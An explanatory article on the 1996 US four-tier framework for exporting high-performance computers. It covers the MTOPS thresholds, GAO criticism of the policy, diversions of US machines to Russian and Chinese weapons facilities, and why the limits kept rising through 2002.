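# The 1996 US four-tier framework for exports of high-performance computers

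## What were the four tiers, and how were their limits chosen?

The four-tier framework governed US exports of powerful computers from January 1996. The Clinton administration sorted every country into one of four tiers, which ran from close allies to states that the US listed as sponsors of terrorism. For each tier it set a license threshold, the computing performance above which an exporter needed individual permission from the government. The threshold for civilian buyers in the third tier, which included China, Russia and India, began at 7,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) and reached 190,000 six years later. In January 2025 the Commerce Department used country tiers again in the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered AI chips. That May it announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it.

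### Computer controls before 1996

Computers have both civilian and military uses, and the US had restricted their export since the 1940s. In 1949 it set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) with its allies to keep Western technology from the Soviet bloc. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006) explains that members kept a common list of controlled goods and could block one another's sales. CoCom ended in 1994, partly because its members no longer agreed on which countries to control. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gave no member a veto. So when the US wrote its four tiers, no joint body could make other suppliers follow them.

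Japan was the only significant rival to the US as a supplier of the fastest computers. In 1984 the two countries agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports, including those to non-communist countries that CoCom did not cover. For the first seven years they worked from a list of the ten or so fastest models, according to Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, and the US published no regulations. Manufacturers came to regard the licensing decisions as arbitrary. In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a threshold of 195 MTOPS. Any computer rated at or above it counted as a supercomputer and needed security safeguards. These safeguards had five levels of strictness, depending on the destination, so countries were already grouped by risk before 1996.

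The limit was soon outdated. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete, and by early 1993 makers of workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used, found their products classed as supercomputers. The Clinton administration proposed a new limit of 2,000 MTOPS that September but settled on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower figure to Japanese protests, while Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, credits lobbying by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

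### What MTOPS measured

These limits were expressed in composite theoretical performance (CTP), a rating that CoCom adopted in 1990 and the US published in its own regulations in 1992. Exporters calculated it from the computer's design, without running a program. The rating depended mainly on how fast each processing element could carry out operations and the length in bits of the numbers it handled. The speed of the machine's internal connections counted for less. Earlier limits had used megaflops, which count only floating-point arithmetic. The CTP also counted other operations, so that officials could rate desktops and supercomputers on the same scale.

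A machine with many processors received one rating for all of them together. In an example from 2002, McLoughlin and Fergusson give a single Itanium chip a CTP of 6,500 MTOPS and a server with 32 processors a CTP of 190,000, somewhat less than 32 times as much. Computers sold separately had no joint rating, even if they were in the same room. This gap mattered more as buyers learned to link them.

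A personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip, an ordinary machine in 1998, was rated at about 408 MTOPS. The ratings of five such PCs added up to about 2,000 MTOPS, and those of seventeen to about 7,000. An MTOPS rating describes raw capacity and does not predict how fast a machine will run a particular program.

### The rule of January 1996

President Clinton announced the new policy on October 6, 1995, and it took effect on January 22, 1996. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) set out the details in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). Exporters then used two kinds of license. A "general license" was a standing permission that required no application, and a "validated license" was individual permission for a particular transaction. The thresholds in the table refer to validated licenses.

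| Tier | Countries | License needed | Policy on applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Canada, Japan, Mexico, Turkey and most of Western Europe | At no performance level | None needed |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Poland and South Africa | Above 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approve |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Saudi Arabia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work; above 7,000 MTOPS for everyone | Case by case for military and weapons users; generally approve for others |
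| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | From 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria; any computer for the other five, with narrow exceptions | Generally deny |

The country counts come from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, which reviewed the policy in *Export Controls* (1998). Officials told its staff that they had placed each country by six criteria:

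- evidence of weapons programs or other activities of security concern
- membership in, or adherence to, nonproliferation and export control agreements
- the quality of the country's own export controls, and the risk that goods would be diverted
- overall relations with the United States
- whether the United Nations had imposed sanctions
- the country's licensing history

Some placements look odd at first, such as Burma and Somalia in Tier 2 and Israel and the three Baltic states in Tier 3. McLoughlin and Fergusson describe Tier 3 as covering countries that posed a risk of proliferation or diversion, either themselves or because of their region, which probably explains why it included several friendlier countries. Laos appears in the published lists for both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

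The Bureau of Export Administration gave the example of a company selling a graphics workstation rated at 5,000 MTOPS to a civilian user in India, for a civilian purpose. India is in Tier 3, the machine falls between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, and the buyer is not military, so the company can ship under a general license. It must keep a record of the date, the buyer, any intermediaries, the machine's rating, the number shipped, the value and the intended use. The buyer may not resell the computer abroad without authorization or give nationals of Tier 4 countries access to it.

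If the buyer is an Indian missile laboratory, the same workstation needs a validated license, and officials weigh the laboratory's work, India's part in weapons proliferation, and its ties to other countries of concern. At 1,500 MTOPS, the tier limits would not require a license even for the laboratory, but a separate policy from 1990 allowed the government to block the export of a computer of any speed if it suspected weapons use. If the buyer is civilian but the machine runs at 8,000 MTOPS, the company has to apply for a license and can generally expect approval.

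Whether a sale needed a license also depended on the buyer's country. Under the tier limits, the company could sell the 5,000 MTOPS workstation or the 8,000 MTOPS machine to any buyer in South Korea, military or civilian, without a license, but a sale at 12,000 MTOPS would need one. A sale to Germany would need no license at any speed. For Syria, the company would have to apply for a license for even the slowest of these machines, and officials would generally refuse.

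If a sale needed a license, the government could attach conditions from a list of 36. These included guards at the site, daily inspection of usage logs, checks on programs before they ran, quarterly audits by an independent consultant and remote access for the exporter's staff. Banks, insurers and airline reservation systems usually qualified for a less strict set.

Most sales never reached that stage. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies exported 3,967 computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS or more, and GAO found that about 92 percent of them fell below 7,000. Of the total, 220 went to Tier 3 countries. China received 77 and India 19, all without individual licenses. The Commerce Department approved 395 computer licenses in fiscal year 1995 but only 42 in fiscal year 1997. In Tier 3, much therefore depended on whether the buyer was civilian or military, and the 1996 rule left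 that judgment to the exporter, which Johnston considers the most significant change.

### Where the numbers came from

The administration took its main figures from a study by Goodman and colleagues, which the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Arms Control. The team had about three months to do the work. It started from three premises that it thought had to hold for any control on computers: some problems important to national security require a high-performance computer (HPC), some countries of concern can make use of one, and the machines have features that make control possible. There would be no reason for the policy if either of the first two were false, and no way to carry it out if the third were.

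From these premises the team derived a floor and a ceiling for the threshold. The floor was the performance of the most powerful computer that a country of concern could already build or that governments could no longer keep from it. The team called a machine "uncontrollable" when tracking it would cost more than government and industry could reasonably spend. Small machines are hard to track when they sell in large numbers through dealers and owners can upgrade them without the maker's help. The team also assumed that a market matures within about two years of a product's launch, so it put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. It expected the floor to rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to more than 16,000 before the end of the decade.

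To set the ceiling, the researchers asked people who did military and weapons computing for the least powerful computer that could do their work, then looked up its CTP. The answers fell into groups. One group of research and development tasks began at roughly 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of military operations, including detailed weather forecasting, battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, began at about 10,000. Raising the threshold from just below such a group to just above it would end control over all of the group's tasks.

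When it announced the rule, the Bureau of Export Administration reasoned that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years, and that those at 10,000 MTOPS and above had a significant number of strategic uses. It used 7,000 as the general limit for Tier 3 and 10,000 as the limit for Tier 2.

But the margin was thin from the start. The floor was projected to reach 7,500 MTOPS by 1997, above the 7,000 MTOPS at which the first group of sensitive tasks began. The threshold would then apply to machines that the study considered uncontrollable. The study recommended a review at least every twelve months, but the administration planned one every 18 to 24 months. The study's findings supported controls only in the short term, partly because most security applications could probably already run on uncontrollable computers or would be able to by the end of the decade, though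 there had not been time for a full survey.

The stricter limit of 2,000 MTOPS for military users in Tier 3 has no such derivation. It was well below the level that the Stanford team considered controllable, and officials could not explain the choice to GAO staff or produce documents about it. The administration had proposed the same number for supercomputers in 1993.

Commercial pressure also played a part. Johnston describes a long campaign by computer makers, who had welcomed the 1993 relaxation of controls and then pressed for more. The Council on Competitiveness, which favored freer trade, estimated the losses from the remaining controls at $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs. In Johnston's account, supporters of trade promotion drove the debate, and the Stanford report gave intellectual support to a view most of the government already held.

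### The GAO's criticism and the Commerce Department's reply

In 1997, after American computers had turned up in Russian and Chinese weapons facilities, Senator Thad Cochran asked the GAO to examine the basis for the decision. The GAO's September 1998 report found two main faults in the Stanford study. The first was that the study lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. It argued that the cost of stopping leaks was no longer tolerable but did not estimate that cost. Its cut-offs were also loose. For example, it said tracking could become difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units.

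The second fault was that the team described only American uses of these computers, although the Commerce and Defense Departments had asked it to assess what countries of concern could do with them. The principal author told the auditors that the government did not collect the necessary data. The administration did not conduct its own threat assessment either. A former Defense Department official said nobody had given the department that task. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how other countries could use HPCs in nuclear weapons work, but the administration did not use it in making the decision.

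The Energy Department finally completed a study of the nuclear risk in June 1998 and concluded that China's program stood to gain the most, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests. It also thought that India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons that May, could now make better use of machines rated at 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. This complicates the argument for both sides, because computers in that range could matter to a weapons program, as the critics feared, but the Stanford team had judged them impossible to control three years earlier.

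The sharpest disagreement was over foreign availability. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, foreign availability means that a restricted country can get comparable goods from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and without restriction, which makes American controls ineffective. A companion GAO report, also titled *Export Controls* (1998), applied this test and found little foreign availability. Three Japanese companies competed with American manufacturers worldwide, and one German and one British company competed with them mainly in Europe. Only the German company had confirmed sales to Tier 3 countries, and those were few. Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom also had their own export controls. American exporters reported no Tier 3 sales lost to foreign competitors.

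The Tier 3 countries also could not easily build substitutes. India's Param computers, which used American microprocessors, ran at about 2,000 MTOPS. China's machines ran at about 2,500, though there was a claim of 13,000 that US officials could not confirm. An Energy Department official said that Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. The GAO concluded that Tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restriction.

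The Commerce Department rejected foreign availability as the test, calling it a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in a global market. It argued that the test should be worldwide availability, regardless of who made the machine. It also said that computers were not a "choke point" for military production, since many security tasks ran well enough on ordinary hardware. The auditors cited the department's March 1998 annual report, which described setting limits above foreign availability as the key to effective controls. When they asked for the research behind the claim that computing power was secondary for many military purposes, the department could cite only the Stanford study.

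The GAO tested whether a foreign company would make the sale if an American one could not, and it had much better evidence on that question. Its test does not show whether an American computer sold legally to a dealer in Europe or Asia will stay there, which was the Stanford team's real concern. The GAO's own work gives that concern some support. Its auditors found exporters listing dealers as end users, and one company whose dealers had resold computers to buyers the company could not name. The Commerce Department had a plausible argument on this point but had gathered almost no data to support it.

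The GAO's associate director, Harold Johnson, told senators that his staff had examined how the administration reached its decision but had not tried to determine the right thresholds, according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). He recommended that the Defense Department first assess how countries of concern used such computers, and at what performance levels. The other agencies could then consider new safeguards, such as judging each machine by the highest performance its owner could upgrade it to.

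## Did the framework keep computers from weapons laboratories and militaries?

The framework did not reliably keep computers from weapons laboratories and militaries. In 1996 and early 1997, American computers reached two Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military institute without the required licenses. Congress responded in November 1997 by making companies notify the government before such sales. Officials then held up some doubtful exports, but they could rarely find out what a foreign owner did with a computer after it arrived.

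### How companies screened their buyers

Just before the 1996 rule, a company needed an individual license to sell a supercomputer to any country except Japan, so officials reviewed the buyer before the machine shipped. Under the new rule, the company itself judged whether the buyer or the intended use was military or weapons-related, and applied for a license only if the rules required one. License applications fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in fiscal year 1997, and approvals fell even more steeply, though GAO cautioned that the new rule might not explain the whole decline. Almost 96 percent of high-performance computer exports over about two years shipped without an individual license.

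Civilian and military buyers were hardest to tell apart in China. Chinese institutes often combined academic, commercial and military work, and some of the information needed to distinguish them was available only to the US government. Officials and industry representatives told the GAO that companies did not know enough to make the distinction. The Bureau of Export Administration gave exporters a list of warning signs and invited them to ask about doubtful customers, but it did not begin publishing the names of organizations involved in weapons of mass destruction until February 1997, a year after the rule took effect.

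The change also made violations harder to prove. When almost every sale needed a license, an unlicensed shipment was itself evidence of an offense. After 1996, the Commerce Department had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the buyer was military or worked on weapons. The regulations did treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

### The Russian weapons laboratories

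In the largest case, the seller knew who the buyer was. *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (USIS Washington File, 1998) gives the Justice Department's account. IBM East Europe/Asia, IBM's Moscow subsidiary, began negotiating in early 1995 with an agent for Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov. In February 1996 IBM applied for a US license to sell the laboratory one RS/6000 computer. The computer was to ship from Germany, which also had to approve the sale and refused in May.

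Around the same time, the subsidiary opened separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of the laboratory's agent. This deal was for a network of smaller RS/6000 machines joined by a high-speed switch, and the subsidiary arranged for laboratory staff to see a similar network at a Japanese government facility. In September 1996 it sold Ofort 16 computers and related equipment for about $1.5 million. Trucks took them from the Netherlands to Sarov in early October, and nobody applied for a license. In mid-October the Commerce Department told IBM that it would not grant the original application. In November Ofort ordered one more computer, which left the Netherlands in February 1997.

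Accounts disagree about the number of machines because some count only the first of these two shipments. The Justice Department and the GAO count 17 across both. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversy Over Russia Supercomputer Purchase* (1997), which relays a New York Times report, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* give 16, the number in the first shipment.

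The subsidiary told IBM headquarters that the computers were for oil field research, according to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). In July 1998 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 counts and received the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, about four times its revenue from the sales, plus a civil penalty of $171,000. Russia refused to return the machines, saying that American negotiators had promised it supercomputers if it signed the nuclear test ban treaty, which the administration denied. In September 1999, when the weapons laboratory had had the first 16 computers for almost three years, the US Energy Department announced an agreement under which they moved to a civilian "open computing center."

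Silicon Graphics, a California manufacturer, supplied the second Russian laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70. The company later pleaded guilty to two felony charges, admitting that it had exported four Challenge L computers, with upgrades and other equipment, in two shipments in 1996. It agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, which also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. For three years it could not use the license exception for computers in sales to Russia.

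### The computer in Changsha

The Chinese case involved one Sun Microsystems server rated at about 2,700 MTOPS. At that rating, an exporter needed a license to sell to a military buyer but not to a civilian one.

In December 1996 Sun's Hong Kong reseller, Automated Systems, sold the server to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Christian Science Monitor's *Is China Diverting High Technology to US Foes?* reported that Sun understood the server was going to a site near Beijing, but that US officials traced it to a military research facility 800 miles from the capital. The reseller's customer had changed before delivery to the Changsha Institute of Science and Technology. The Bureau of Export Administration alleged in its *Charging Letter* (2002) that a Sun subsidiary had caused someone to give investigators a false end user and a false end use, "city electricity."

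China's trade ministry first told the US embassy that the Changsha institute had no military ties. It later said that the real buyer was a company with military ties and that the institute did not exist. The US settlement papers list the institute's street address and its other name, the National University of Defense Technology.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright raised the matter with China's foreign minister in June 1997. By mid-September China had asked to send the computer back, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Returns Supercomputer, Adopts New Rules in Advance of Summit* (1997), and it was back in the United States by early November. William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said the episode "shows that the system works." The Washington Examiner opinion article *Guess Who's Misusing a Computer?* replied that officials had found the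 diversion only because congressional committees asked them to investigate. The reply is fairly persuasive, because a company's routine records would not have exposed a buyer with a falsified identity.

The penalties came six years later and were small. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Sun Microsystems, Inc. Settles Charges over Unlicensed Exports and Failure to Comply* (2003) that Sun and two subsidiaries would pay $291,000 to settle 24 charges, which also covered two servers that Sun had sold in December 1997 knowing they were for the Egyptian Army. Automated Systems paid $22,000. At the time of the Changsha sale, the maximum civil penalty was $11,000 per violation.

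### Congress's response

President Clinton had twice threatened to veto new computer controls, but he signed them on November 18, 1997, as part of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1998. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* attributes the provisions to reports of American computers in Russian and Chinese military facilities. The act changed the procedure for Tier 3 in four ways:

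- An exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, even to a civilian buyer.
- Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then had ten days to object. A single objection meant that the exporter had to apply for a license.
- The Commerce Department had to carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check on the machine, for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS.
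- If the president raised the 2,000 MTOPS notification level, the change could not take effect until Congress had had 180 days to review it. Changes to the list of Tier 3 countries required 120 days.

Reinsch called the scheme unrealistic. In testimony that the Bureau of Export Administration published, he repeated the argument that exports of machines at this level could not be controlled and predicted that manufacturers would start selling a single chip rated at 2,000 MTOPS within a year. He also expected the mandatory visits to waste inspectors' time and the new procedure to help foreign competitors.

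The notices did give the government a chance to use information that exporters lacked. Between February 1998, when the procedure began, and March 1999, companies proposed 938 exports. GAO reported in September 1999 that the agencies let 828 go ahead and required license applications for 101, mostly because they suspected military or weapons work. Most of those applications involved China, India and Israel. In nine cases the agencies required a license for a buyer of concern that had already received an American HPC without one. This is the most direct evidence that company screening had let such buyers through, although officials may have learned more about some of them after the earlier sale.

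A Defense Department study of November 1998 acknowledged that, in the review, officials assumed a buyer was legitimate if they had no information on it. The department also warned that a buyer could order a machine rated just below the license threshold and later add processors rated under 2,000 MTOPS each, which required no notice. Agencies gave the GAO no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, but they had few means of detecting such upgrades.

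Most sales continued as before. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved 4,092 HPCs for export to Tier 3 countries, 1,924 of them to China. In a second 1999 report, GAO found that only 141 of the total, or 3.4 percent, had required a license.

### What inspectors could verify

The mandatory visits greatly increased the workload. Embassy staff had made 20 checks on exported computers in the three years before the GAO's 1998 review, and special teams from Washington had made another 19 visits in 1997. The act required checks on all 390 HPCs exported to Tier 3 in fiscal year 1998 alone. When the GAO reported in September 1999, the Commerce Department had completed 104 of these checks, or about 27 percent.

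The department described all 104 completed checks as favorable, meaning that someone had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export. Another check, not yet complete, had found that two computers might have been diverted to a military user. Nearly two-thirds of the 286 computers still to be checked were in China. By 2002 the backlog had reportedly reached about 700 visits.

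Inspectors who visited a site could confirm that a computer was in the right building, which ruled out a physical diversion, but they could learn little about its use. Energy Department laboratory officials told the GAO that an owner could easily hide what the machine was doing, and the inspectors had no special training in computers. Experts could have examined the data stored on the machine, but this would have been expensive and more intrusive than most owners would accept.

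Officials made little use of the stricter conditions they could attach to licenses. Commerce officials said they no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They considered these safeguards the exporter's responsibility.

China had refused visits until June 1998, when it agreed to an arrangement with the Commerce Department. Under it, China treated American requests as non-binding, had its own ministry conduct the checks, admitted US embassy staff only by invitation, and allowed no check more than six months after a computer arrived. The arrangement did not cover earlier shipments, and it excluded most later ones because they lacked a Chinese government certificate naming the end user. By mid-November 1998 the two sides had completed one visit.

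### The Cox Committee and the administration's reply

A House select committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox made these terms public and called them "wholly inadequate." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer to China*, the House set up the committee in 1998, partly because of allegations about American satellite companies. Congress had passed the 1997 act before the committee existed, though some later accounts present the act as a response to the committee's findings.

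The committee's public report, released in May 1999, estimated that China might have received 603 American HPCs since 1996 and noted that sales were growing quickly. Exporters had shipped 23 computers to China under the license exception in 1996 and 123 in 1997, and they gave notice of another 434 in the first nine months of 1998. About 77 percent of the machines were rated below 4,000 MTOPS. Chinese organizations that developed missiles, submarines and military aircraft were among the buyers.

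The committee also judged that China had been using HPCs for nuclear weapons work. Its evidence for this was weaker than its sales figures. It acknowledged that there was little information on how China used the computers, and said that diversion to unauthorized military uses was possible because there were no effective checks.

The administration agreed with most of the committee's recommendations but not with all of its analysis. The White House's *Response to the Report of the Select Committee on U.S. National Security* (1999) stated that the administration had not licensed any HPC to China for military purposes. This was a weak answer to the committee's main concern, because most of the computers had gone to China without individual licenses. The administration had a better argument on inspections. It said that no country, including China, would agree to visits without notice, and that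 even Britain, France and Germany did not let US officials do checks on their territory. Those governments did the checks themselves and passed on the results.

### How much the diversions mattered

The Energy Department's June 1998 study is the best source on how useful the computers were to a nuclear weapons program. According to GAO's summary, their usefulness depended on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on the owner's test data. Designers check a simulation by running it on a past explosion and comparing the results. The further a new design departs from tested ones, the less they can trust the simulation's results.

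Russia had less to gain than China because it had already tested its weapons extensively. It could still use the computers to gain confidence that its existing warheads would work. In January 1997, Victor Mikhailov, then Russia's atomic energy minister, described much the same purpose for the Sarov machines. The IBM sale was a serious crime, but it probably did more to help Russia maintain its arsenal than to give it new capabilities.

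For China, the legal sales probably mattered more than the one known diversion. The Changsha server was returned about eight months after delivery, while hundreds of similar machines stayed in China. The Cox Committee thought computers of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS could help with two-dimensional simulations of nuclear weapons, although it could not say how much. Full three-dimensional simulations, which China would need to assess major design changes without testing, required a million MTOPS or more. That was about a hundred times the rating of the most powerful American computers China had received.

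The Washington Post opinion article *Helping Others Build the Bomb* (1998) cited the Energy Department's findings as proof that the 1996 rule had freed for export the computers that China, India and Pakistan needed to improve their bombs. Reinsch, by contrast, had argued that speed made little difference to weapons design below 7,000 MTOPS. The department's finding on India and Pakistan counts against his argument, because it concerned machines rated at 4,000 MTOPS or less. But some of those machines were also below the level at which Congress required notice, and a country building its first, simple nuclear weapon could manage with personal computers, which no tier limit would have stopped it from getting.

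There was almost no evidence about the use of HPCs for non-nuclear weapons. The Changsha institute taught missile and rocket technology, which the Energy Department's study did not cover. When the GAO asked how particular countries would use HPCs to develop missiles or chemical, biological and conventional weapons, officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information.

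## Why did the limits keep rising?

The limits kept rising mainly because ordinary business computers became fast enough to reach them. This is threshold erosion, in which a fixed performance limit stops separating sensitive machines from ordinary ones. Between July 1999 and January 2002, the Clinton and Bush administrations raised the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3 five times. They based the increases largely on what manufacturers expected to sell. The GAO objected that the administrations had not worked out what foreign militaries could do with the extra computing power.

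### The limits from 1996 to 2002

An exporter needed an individual license for any computer above these levels, given in MTOPS.

| Announced | In force | Tier 3, civilian | Tier 3, military | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 6, 1995 | January 22, 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| July 1, 1999 | August 3, 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 23, 2000) | 20,000 |
| February 1, 2000 | March 10, 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 (from August 14, 2000) | 33,000 |
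| August 3, 2000 | October 13, 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 45,000 |
| January 10, 2001 | January 19, 2001 (published) | 85,000 | 85,000 | No limit; merged into Tier 1 |
| January 2, 2002 | March 3, 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | No limit |

Secondary accounts disagree on some details, so the table follows the official notices. The 1999 figures come from the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). The figures for 2000 come from the March notice in the Federal Register (2000) and the Bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The last two rows come from the Bureau's later notices (2001, 2002). McLoughlin and Fergusson give 30,000 for Tier 2 in February 2000 and March 5 as the starting date in 2002. Wagner, in *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*, expected the 85,000 limit to start on February 26, 2001.

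The civilian limit rose about 27-fold, from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, all in the 30 months after July 1, 1999. The first three increases multiplied it by four and the last two by almost seven. It doubled roughly every six months in that period, much faster than computers were improving. But it had not changed in the previous three and a half years, so over the whole six years it doubled about every 15 months, a rate similar to that of desktop computers' improvement. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktops in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, compared with about 408 for an ordinary PC in 1998.

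The military limit rose even more, by a factor of 95. Its first two increases took effect five or six months after the civilian ones because the administration tied them to the notification level, and Congress required a six-month wait before any change to that level took effect. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

The increases also undid much of the 1997 act. From March 20, 2001, the notification level matched the license threshold, so the ten-day review no longer covered any sales that could be made without a license. According to the Commerce Department notice *High Performance Computer Export*, exporters stopped filing post-shipment reports on computers rated at 85,000 MTOPS or less.

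### Faster chips and larger servers

The administration usually forecast which machines manufacturers would soon sell in large numbers and set the limit just above them. In mid-1999 a desktop with Intel's Pentium III chip ran at about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. The White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) predicted single chips above 2,000 MTOPS by early 2000. A personal computer with one such chip would fall under the notification rule, and a server with a handful of them would exceed the 7,000 MTOPS limit.

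GAO described how officials arrived at a limit of 28,000 MTOPS a year later. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one rated at 6,100 that fall. A machine with four of the new chips would reach about 24,000 MTOPS. The president's report to Congress also predicted that eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS would be widely available in early 2001. The administration set the limit slightly above that rating.

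The 190,000 MTOPS limit came from the server with 32 Itanium chips. The limit rose from 28,000 mainly because the size of machine that the government treated as ordinary went from eight processors to 32. Faster chips contributed little, since each Itanium, at 6,500 MTOPS, was only slightly faster than the 6,100 MTOPS chip expected in 2000.

### Upgrades after sale

A buyer could also raise a computer's rating after delivery. GAO gave the example of a machine with four processor slots that ships with only one filled. The exporter rates it as a single-processor computer and probably needs no license. The buyer then purchases three more processors, which do not need licenses either, and installs them. With the 6,100 MTOPS chips, this would raise the machine's rating to about 24,000 MTOPS.

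The rules did cover parts that an exporter knew would push an older computer past the limit. But ordinary processors sold in huge numbers through many dealers, who would rarely know which computer a chip was for. Rating each machine with all its slots full, as the GAO's Harold Johnson had suggested in 1999, would have helped with this example. Critics replied that owners could still install the next generation of chips.

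Easier upgrading also ended the separate limit for military buyers. Officials had justified the two limits by arguing that eight-processor machines were harder to obtain and assemble than four-processor ones. By August 2000 they no longer believed this, because suitable processors, circuit boards and operating systems were available worldwide. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Revises Computer Export Control Regulations* pointed out that merging the limits more than doubled the one for military buyers. Buyers working on nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs remained subject to separate restrictions.

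### Clusters

Clustering was a harder problem because a limit on single machines could not prevent it. A buyer could order many ordinary computers, none of which needed a license, and connect them with standard network equipment. Software, some of it free on the internet, divided a problem among the machines and combined the results.

In May 1999 a technical committee that advised the Commerce Department reported that clusters of readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS. This was ten times the civilian limit at the time and two and a half times the 28,000 limit of August 2000. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, confirmed the figure in February 2000 and estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 percent to the cost of the computers. Tier 3 countries were already building clusters, including one at a research center in India. A second Indian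 facility advertised its own cluster design while it was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers that posed a risk of diversion to weapons programs.

In its December 2000 report, GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it could not stop countries of concern from linking less powerful computers into clusters. The administration had discussed clusters in its reports to Congress but had not mentioned that they already exceeded the new limits.

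A cluster was not as good as a single machine with the same total rating. Its computers lose time passing intermediate results over the network, and some problems cannot be split into parts that many machines can work on at once. Livermore found that commercial clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to run than to build, because the staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand without a manufacturer's software. Livermore thought this would matter less in India and China, where skilled labor was cheap.

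The Defense Department was divided on how much clusters mattered. GAO reported in August 2002 that two Defense offices believed countries of concern could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS, and that this made all controls on high-performance computers ineffective. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought these countries still faced serious obstacles. A department study from October 2001 found that clusters did not match stand-alone machines and that their use abroad did not justify freeing every class of computer from export controls.

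### What MTOPS got wrong

By 2000 government and industry experts agreed that MTOPS was a poor measure even for single machines. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock rate, the number of cycles it completes each second. It did not properly reflect how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or how quickly data moved around the machine, which often determine how fast a program runs. Two computers that ran programs equally fast could therefore fall on opposite sides of the limit. At a meeting in December 1997, experts had found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to grow.

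The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explained two further errors, one of which involved short numbers. Makers of cheap chips had added circuits that performed many operations on short numbers, mainly for multimedia. These operations counted toward the MTOPS rating but did little for scientific work, so the rating could overstate a chip's scientific ability by up to a factor of two.

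The other error was that the MTOPS formula did not distinguish ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers. Vector machines were much better at some national security work. MTOPS therefore tended to overrate mass-market computers, which governments could hardly control, and underrate the special-order machines that they could control.

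The Commerce Department's advisers looked for a replacement for MTOPS. Counting processors would have been simple, and the limit would not have needed raising whenever chips got faster, but the industry had no agreed definition of a processor. Ratings based on a standard test program would have varied with the operating system, and some industry representatives warned that manufacturers would design around the test. Another proposal was to index the limit to sales or to a public list of the world's 500 fastest computers. The Defense Department had refused automatic indexing in 1999, and one official objected that a sales index would have no basis in national security. The 1997 act also required the use of MTOPS, so the administration could not replace it without a change in the law.

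### Availability or security?

The White House gave two main reasons for the 1999 increase. First, companies were making servers and workstations by the million, and the White House considered goods sold on that scale impossible to control. Second, the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between computers that were useful to a military and those that were not. That finding was a change from 1995, when the administration had relied on the Stanford study's groups of military tasks.

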